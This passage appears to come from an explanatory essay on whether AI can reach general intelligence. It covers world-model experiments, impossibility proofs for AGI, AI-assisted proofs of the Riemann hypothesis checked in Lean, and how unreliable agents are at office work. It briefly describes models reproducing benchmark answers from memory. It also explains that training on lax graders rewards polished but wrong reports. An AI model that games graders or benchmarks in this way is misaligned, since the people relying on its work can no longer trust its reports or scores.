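where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match.

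Researchers then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched those outputs. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and left out distance. When given the outputs of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

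That comparison was partly unfair. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses, and got another nonsensical formula.

They also tested Othello. Their networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, which suggests that the networks represented as much of the board as their task required. Learning to predict moves still clearly taught them something about the board. A transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy if it had first been trained on games, and 75% if it hadn't. The Othello-GPT and orbit network results are therefore less contradictory than they seem, because training on prediction can produce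 a usable representation of the current state without producing the law behind it.

In February 2026, a Stanford team found out why the orbit network had missed Newton's law (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, 2026). One problem was that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Using ordinary numbers fixed this, but small errors then grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the training inputs mostly solved that second problem, for much the same reason that RoboJEPA benefits from training on its own mistakes.

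Even then, the network represented ellipses more accurately than forces. That changed when they let it see only the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

When the network saw only two of the planet's positions, it had everything it needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It therefore had to compute the acceleration, and probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 when the network saw a hundred positions. With a hundred positions, it could continue the ellipse instead, which also gave better predictions far ahead.

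This result shows that such networks can represent Newtonian forces, but not that they would learn them unaided. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two, and the planets in their data all orbited a sun of the same mass. They also used probes and didn't repeat the test on new tasks.

Unlike these networks, LLMs were trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the force at ten points along it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the values at the other points. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models date from 2025, but it shows that a model can learn Newton's law from text and still not recognise a case of it.

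LeCun's unqualified claim that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions is now too strong, given how GPT-6 Astra played ARC Prize's games. But those games have exact rules, so his claim about noisy, continuous environments remains unresolved.

### Driverless cars, robots and Musk's claim

On 22 November 2026, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Elon Musk wrote on X that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived". El Cronista (2026) noted that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. LeCun replied the same day that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robot that comes close to an untrained 8-year-old (NDTV, 2026).

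A level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions with no human help. Waymo's cars drive themselves only in areas the company has approved, which makes them level 4, and Tesla's customers have to supervise theirs. LeCun is therefore right about level 5. But he holds cars to a higher standard than teenagers, because a teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in all conditions either, and many places restrict new drivers at night for that reason. NDTV quotes one person who claimed in reply that superhuman driverless cars already carry paying customers. Driverless cars do carry customers, but whether they are superhuman depends on how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers on the same roads, and the person gave no crash rates.

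The figures for robots support LeCun better. In the October tests on a real arm, the best system succeeded in 53% of its attempts to move an object from one place to another, while an 8-year-old would succeed nearly every time. None of the systems had special training for the task, so this is close to the comparison LeCun had in mind, although the child has had eight years of handling things. The tests cover one arm in a research setting. A factory robot programmed for a single job is far more dependable, but it can't do other jobs.

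Whether this refutes Musk depends on what he meant by superintelligence. If it means beating people at everything, a robot that drops half of what it picks up is enough to prove him wrong. He may have meant only that AI now far exceeds the best people at some kinds of intellectual work. LeCun's examples are irrelevant to that claim, but by that standard chess programs were already superintelligent in the 1990s. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers play games at an adult level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This unevenness is therefore old and wouldn't by itself show that progress has stopped.

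### Should a test of general intelligence include physical skill?

Hendrycks and colleagues left touch and movement out of their test, while OpenAI's charter implicitly includes them, since much valuable work is manual. The best argument for leaving them out is that a person paralysed from the neck down can have full general intelligence, so a test that such a person would fail measures something other than general intelligence.

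LeCun's views make it easier to defend excluding physical tasks. He says evolution specialised people for the physical world. If so, the tasks that come naturally to cats and small children are the ones evolution has had the longest to prepare animals for, and failing at them may show only that a machine is unlike an animal, not that it lacks general intelligence.

But the paralysed person can still see that a stack of plates is about to fall and tell someone else how to stop it. LeCun's argument is about this mental ability, which researchers can test separately from motor control by showing a system a video and asking what will happen next or what someone should do. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined system scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, but only 44.5% on MVP, which gives credit only for answering both questions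 in a matched pair correctly. A test of general intelligence should include questions like these but not require the system to operate a gripper. An AI system that runs a warehouse has to know which boxes will crush the ones beneath them, even if people do all the lifting.

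## Has anyone proved that machines cannot reach general intelligence?

LeCun thinks LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, but he is trying to build other machines that might. Two groups of academics go further. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that nobody can produce a human-like mind by training a system on human behaviour in any realistic amount of time. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that general AI is impossible by any method, because mathematics can't describe minds well enough. If either group is right, no amount of progress on tests will lead to AGI.

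### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia has perfect records of how people behave, can use any training method that exists or ever will, and knows that a suitable program exists.

Each situation s is a string of n bits, so n measures how complicated situations can get. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Some pairs of situation and behaviour are more common than others, and D, the distribution, is this pattern of frequencies. Ingenia can draw examples from D. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

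Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The program must choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would. If there are ten possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². With that margin and n = 100, a success rate of 20.01% would be enough. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts.

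Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. For an intractable problem, the number of steps grows faster, such as 2^n. When n is 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2^n is 1,024. But when n is 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2^n.

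### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to work out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is intractable, given some widely believed conjectures.

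Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as though they were human behaviour, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. The user would test the program it returned on new examples, repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck, and keep the best program. The method should find a program that beats a coin toss if a perfect program exists, and it can't if none exists. The user could therefore tell from the best test score which case holds, which would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

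The proof only works if Ingenia's method succeeds on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those examples may have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean human behaviour when they describe the problem, but any distribution in their proof. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

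A cipher illustrates the difference. Suppose the strings are random and each answer is one bit of the string's encryption under a secret key. A short program containing the key gets every answer right, but if the cipher is good, nobody can learn that program from examples in a reasonable time. Human behaviour has much more structure for a learner to use. Guerzhoy notes, for instance, that people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

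If D can be anything, Guerzhoy says, the theorem shows only that some functions can't be learned, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. He adds that if "AGI" were replaced with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the same proof would show that learning to do this is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012.

Limiting D to actual human behaviour wouldn't fix the proof either. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behaviour, so a method that ignored its data and printed that program would solve the problem quickly. Nobody knows how to write this method, but the problem is intractable only if no fast method exists, even an unknown one. A working proof has to cover a range of distributions wide enough that no method could have the answer built in, and all of them must resemble human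 behaviour.

### Can the theorem be rescued?

Van Rooij and colleagues could best defend their argument by saying that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. They describe human-level intelligence as the ability to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, and a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. People have small working memories, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier task. Most of the algorithms people carry out may also be known already, so the training data can include code for them. Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved machines can't learn human-like behaviour, but he doesn't claim to have shown that they can.

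Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems, which they call "decoys" and say don't meet even its low standard. That is hard to believe of LLMs, which nearly always answer English questions with relevant English sentences. Such answers are far more human-like than random strings of the same length. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations get more complicated, so success at today's sizes doesn't contradict it. But the theorem doesn't give the size at which failure begins, and the situations people meet in a lifetime are limited in size.

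Their argument is stronger against the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody has proved that either, as Guerzhoy agrees. But their standard is demanding, because they think anyone who says the search for AGI is bound to succeed must prove that a fast procedure for it exists. Engineers had no such proof before they trained networks to label photographs or play Go.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced people. If no physical process could feasibly produce people, then either they exist through an astronomically unlikely accident or P = NP, which would mean that many problems that look intractable aren't. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process can produce a mind. It is weaker against the theorem, because evolution never had to copy an existing species' behaviour from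 examples. Children are a closer comparison because they learn much of human behaviour that way, although they start with human brains.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in an essay defending a book they first published in 2022, argue that no computer program can reproduce the behaviour of a complex system, such as the one that produces human intelligence. They call a system complex if it keeps evolving, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Their argument doesn't depend on computing time or, since they are strict materialists, on anything non-physical in the mind.

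The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95, so she loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the expected amount is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

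Machine learning minimises the average error on past examples, and the usual guarantees that a system will also do well on new cases apply only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their environment are non-ergodic, so new cases never come from the same distribution, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

They also answer two theoretical defences of AI. The first is the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. They reply, correctly, that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't show that training will find the right weights. The second is the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply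 that this is a conjecture, that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and that even an exact simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment. The last reply weakens their case, because people can't predict an open environment either and are still intelligent.

### The attack on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, was released, leading models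 scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the newer problems are harder, which explains some of this gap.

The memorised solutions OpenAI found make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests it found make them too low by rejecting correct solutions. The memorisation supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument, and they cite further evidence of it. In one study, commercial models could guess the incorrect options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

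Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks don't show that an ability is absent, and that models keep making smaller gains on tests that resist contamination. They still predict that models will fail if testers keep the questions out of training data and constantly replace them. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's private games count against this prediction, although those games have much simpler rules than the environments they have in mind.

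### Does a machine have to model a mind to match it?

Even if nobody can model a person exactly, a machine might match a person's performance without copying the person. AlphaGo beat the best Go players without a model of their brains. Go is a closed system with fixed rules, unlike a conversation, so Landgrebe and Smith could reject the comparison. But tomorrow's weather forecast is usually good enough to plan by, even though the atmosphere is an open system that nobody can model exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they count LLMs among them. The lack of an exact model doesn't determine how well a partial one can perform, so we need evidence to find out.

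Their argument about changing distributions has a similar gap, because a method without a guarantee may still work. There is also a limit to how much a given change can hurt. Let R₀ be a model's error rate on the old distribution and R₁ its error rate on the new one, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then

R₁ ≤ R₀ + d

If a model was wrong 2% of the time and d is 0.05, it will now be wrong at most 7% of the time. The argument from non-ergodicity shows at most that d isn't zero. Conditions sometimes change so much that d is large and the formula guarantees very little. But people also make more mistakes when that happens, and a machine only has to cope about as well as they do.

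Peters's gamble is easy to manage. A player who stakes only a quarter of her money each round multiplies her total by 1.125 if she wins and by 0.9 if she loses, for a typical gain of about 0.6% a round, and she doesn't have to predict anything. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That is reasonable, but they then have to show what makes real systems harder to manage, because non-ergodicity alone isn't enough.

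They also say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must think some arrangement of matter can do this. They rule out computers because, they argue, nobody can obtain an adequate model, either by writing one down or by training a network. For trained networks, this claim depends mainly on the argument about changing distributions, which shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

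### What would a real proof have to show?

A successful impossibility proof would need an exact definition of human-level performance, and researchers haven't agreed on one. It would also have to describe the structure of human behaviour and prove that every feasible method fails despite that structure, on problems of realistic size. Guerzhoy finds that many skeptical arguments, including LeCun's about world models, are claims that networks couldn't learn an ability from a feasible amount of data, even if they could represent it. Such claims are hard to prove. Hirahara and Nanashima showed that a form of efficient learning from sequences is possible if all problems in NP are easy on average, so a proof that rules out this kind of learning would also have to show that some of those problems are hard on average, which nobody has done.

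The proof would also have to show that the failures matter in practice. A worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some case or, as in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, on some distribution of cases. Finding the shortest route through many stops is intractable in this sense, if the usual conjectures are true. Delivery companies still find good routes every day, because real maps aren't designed to be difficult and a route that is 1% too long does little harm. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a system may be able to exploit a regularity in the particular case, accept an approximation or avoid the problem altogether.

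Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make a similar distinction. Earlier work had proved that any language model will give false answers on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can have a tiny total probability, so users may almost never enter one.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, which means being right in every case and not only in typical ones. For example, a system that gets only the usual sums right hasn't fully learned to add, because someone who understands addition can add any two numbers. This is a good reason to want more than high average scores. But people also make mistakes in long sums, so a standard of never failing would exclude them too.

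Worst cases matter most when someone chooses them on purpose, as the designer of a cipher does. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. People can't break a good cipher either, so a machine that can't is no worse than a person in this respect.

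## Why can AI prove famous theorems and still fail at office work?

Nobody has proved that AGI is impossible, so the dispute depends on what AI systems can do, and their results are very uneven. In the autumn of 2026, they helped solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but in the same months agents often needed a person's help to finish half a day's work. Either fact alone gives a misleading idea of how close AI is to general intelligence.

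### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the estimate by less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π), for any x above about 2,700. At x = 1 million, that limit is about 550, and the actual difference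 is about 130.

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). They built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar problem about curves. In simplified form, Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point, as (x − 2)³ has at 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N points is a zero m times over, N is at most D/m.

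Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. In his note, Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem, and that he steered the work towards a part of number theory where the same tricks might apply. This led to a long chain of transformations, called theta lifts, that would take the place of the repeated zeros. Claude worked out that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links.

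Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. But he chose the approach. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert steering it, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

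### What Lean checks

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of an ordinary paper. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the step, so nobody has to trust Claude or read all the code.

A proof can pass this check and still be useless, for example if the code proves something other than the famous problem. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, said they had full confidence in the proof. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified four things:

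1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and specialists had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves Mathlib's statement and not an altered version. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several checkers written by other people accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result.

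Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The experts think everything has held up, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026), although one graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw spread widely among AI skeptics. The proof could now be wrong only if several independently written programs shared a fault or specialists had misread a short, well-known definition.

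The headlines slightly exaggerated the scope. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code covers it only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, while the name often refers to much broader families.

### A proof that people can't yet explain

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and 17 million lines of uncommented code don't make that clear. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written version runs to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it ran to more than 250,000, but admitted on 23 November that the number was a joke.

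Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions they had made with Claude, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein checked the shortest version and found no errors.

Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language has gone more slowly. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and doesn't prove any of them outright. Two other AI-assisted explanations run to more than a thousand pages each and have had no full human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central argument, drawing on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work.

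The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided what to do about the proof. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. The prize depends on publication and credit as well as correctness, so the delay isn't a reason to doubt the proof.

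### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI's results show more of what a model can do without an expert steering it. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The prompt told it to solve the problem even if it was open.

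If each family of results came from one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That rate would be unacceptable for an accountant, but it is remarkably high for unsolved research problems. The figure is rough because some families may cover several problems and some results may be wrong. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

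OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and released a paper and Lean code. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The result is therefore probably correct, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

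On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. At the time, nobody outside the team had checked it, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted, and they hadn't released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

Lean can't settle whether a proof answers the original problem, as another of OpenAI's claims shows. In October the company said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe subatomic forces. This would be half of another Clay prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code corresponds to the problem. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*,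 replies that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced. Both sides could accept the code and still disagree about what the problem requires.

### How agents do at ordinary work

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on computer tasks and scores them in two ways. Full completion counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, while partial scoring gives credit for each part. Suppose a task has five parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Its average partial score is 90%, but it completes the whole task only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. With ten parts, full completion falls to 35%.

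An employer who wants to hand over a job needs to know how often the agent completes the whole job, because someone has to find and fix whatever it left wrong. A score that gives partial credit is more useful to someone who plans to finish the job themselves. If GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% counts only finished tasks, the model failed to finish more than a quarter of the tasks it was given. If the score includes any partial credit, the unfinished share is larger.

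The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is closer to paid work. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of the projects. Those agents are about a year older than the models that proved these theorems, so the score is poor evidence about current systems. It better shows how far a model's test results could differ from its value to a client, since models of that period already did very well on mathematics and programming tests.

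*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent agents on AI research, the work their own developers do. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

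Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, the cases suggest a difference between two parts of the work. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but it can't run a program to find out whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether the evidence is convincing.

In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These figures cover only successful tasks, so the share of all attempts that succeeded without help must be even lower. If 80%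 of attempts succeeded, for instance, fewer than 40% succeeded without help.

The Riemann proof would also count as a success with human intervention, and people don't think less of it for that. The amount and kind of help matter a lot, but a single percentage doesn't show whether a person briefly answered an agent's question or rescued a failing task. The percentage does show that people couldn't yet leave these agents alone for an afternoon and rely on them to finish the work.

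### What a reliable checker makes possible

Automatic checking explains much of this unevenness. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. In n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 attempts. A checker such as Lean can then pick out the correct proofs and discard the rest, so the whole system nearly always succeeds even though almost all of the model's attempts are wrong. Without a checker, somebody has to find about three correct proofs among 300 plausible ones.

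The checker also has to be very strict. If it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99f)

| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |

A manager who skims reports and misses one serious mistake in ten would be a fairly good reviewer by ordinary standards. But with a model this unreliable, 91% of the reports she approved would be wrong.

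Checking also stops errors from adding up. According to Maier, the Riemann code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones). If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, about 82 would be wrong. A single wrong one could ruin the proof. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the model has to redo only the ones that fail.

Developers use the same checkers to score answers with little effort during reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards. If the reward instead comes from a grader that often approves polished but wrong reports, training makes such reports more common.

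Office work rarely has such a checker. Suppose the accountant whose firm's financial year starts in April asks an agent to prepare figures for the board. The agent can add everything up correctly and still get the job wrong, because the board expects separate figures for a subsidiary the firm plans to sell. Nobody wrote this down, since everyone involved already knew it. Software could check the totals but not whether the board got what it needed.

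Feedback is also slow and hard to interpret. The accountant may not find out about the mistake until someone asks about it in a meeting a week later. If a hiring plan fails after a year, nobody can say for certain whether the plan was at fault. Retries can also do harm. A model can try 300 proofs and discard the failures, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a client.

The gap should close sooner for office work that is easier to check. A program can test whether an agent changed the right setting or put the right number in a cell, so developers can train models on many copies of such tasks. That may explain why Astra's scores on computer tasks are already fairly high, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to confirm this.

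### General reasoning, or skill at what can be checked?

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, AI that can produce such proofs may be close to superintelligence, or its ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In the second case, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

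A more careful version of the optimistic view is that models already reason well in general but lack context at work. A mathematical problem includes everything the solver needs, but the accountant's task doesn't. The breadth of the Riemann proof fits this view. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Lean only checks ideas, and blindly generating steps until one passed would hardly have produced the idea of a chain with √X links.

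The narrower view is that models reason well where answers can be checked, because developers trained them on such tasks, and less well elsewhere. The results of Kirgis and colleagues fit this view better, since the agents failed at the part of research that can't be checked, in a field that models have learned well. But the researchers may have had unwritten standards that the agents were never given, in which case missing context would explain the failure.

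Theorems and office work differ in both respects, so comparing them can't settle this. The other two corners of this table would provide more useful evidence.

| | Software can check the result | Only people can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| The task includes all the context | Proving a stated theorem | Explaining a known proof clearly |
| Important context is missing | Repairing a firm's undocumented software until it passes hidden tests | Most office work |

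Explaining the Riemann proof is already a partial test. All the information is in the code, but no program can check whether a mathematician will find an explanation clear. Claude helped cut the code by more than 99% in five days, with Lean able to check every change. The AI-assisted explanations, however, remained long or incomplete. This is only weak evidence for the narrower view, because mathematicians also need months to digest a new proof of this size, and Alpöge admitted that he hadn't tried to make the original readable.

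A better experiment would give agents office tasks that can't be checked automatically, along with all the context an experienced employee has, including past reports, correspondence and a colleague who answers questions. Skilled newcomers would get the same tasks and context, and judges who didn't know who had done the work would compare the results. If missing context is the main problem, the agents should do about as well as the newcomers. If they still did much worse, the narrower view would look right.

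OpenAI's October manuscripts offer another test, because more than half of the main results came without formal proofs. If these results turn out to be wrong far more often than the model's confidence suggested, its reasoning still depends heavily on an outside checker. If nearly all of them are correct, the model has learned to assess mathematical arguments without one. That would be good evidence of reliable reasoning, but only in mathematics, where the model had plenty of checked examples to learn from.

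The proofs matter even on the narrower view. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Parts of AI research can be tested this way, since a developer can measure whether a change makes training faster or lowers a model's error. The choice of which question to study is much harder to test, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at something similar. Yudkowsky's argument would be much stronger if agents chose their own questions and produced research that independent experts accepted without people having to repair it.

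## What separates an assistant from an agent, and why do developers build agents?

An AI system that works on a research question for five hours but needs a person's help twice is hard to classify. It chooses most of its own steps, as an agent does, but a person still makes some decisions, as with an assistant. Many products are mixtures like this, so anyone who compares them has to specify what the person still does.

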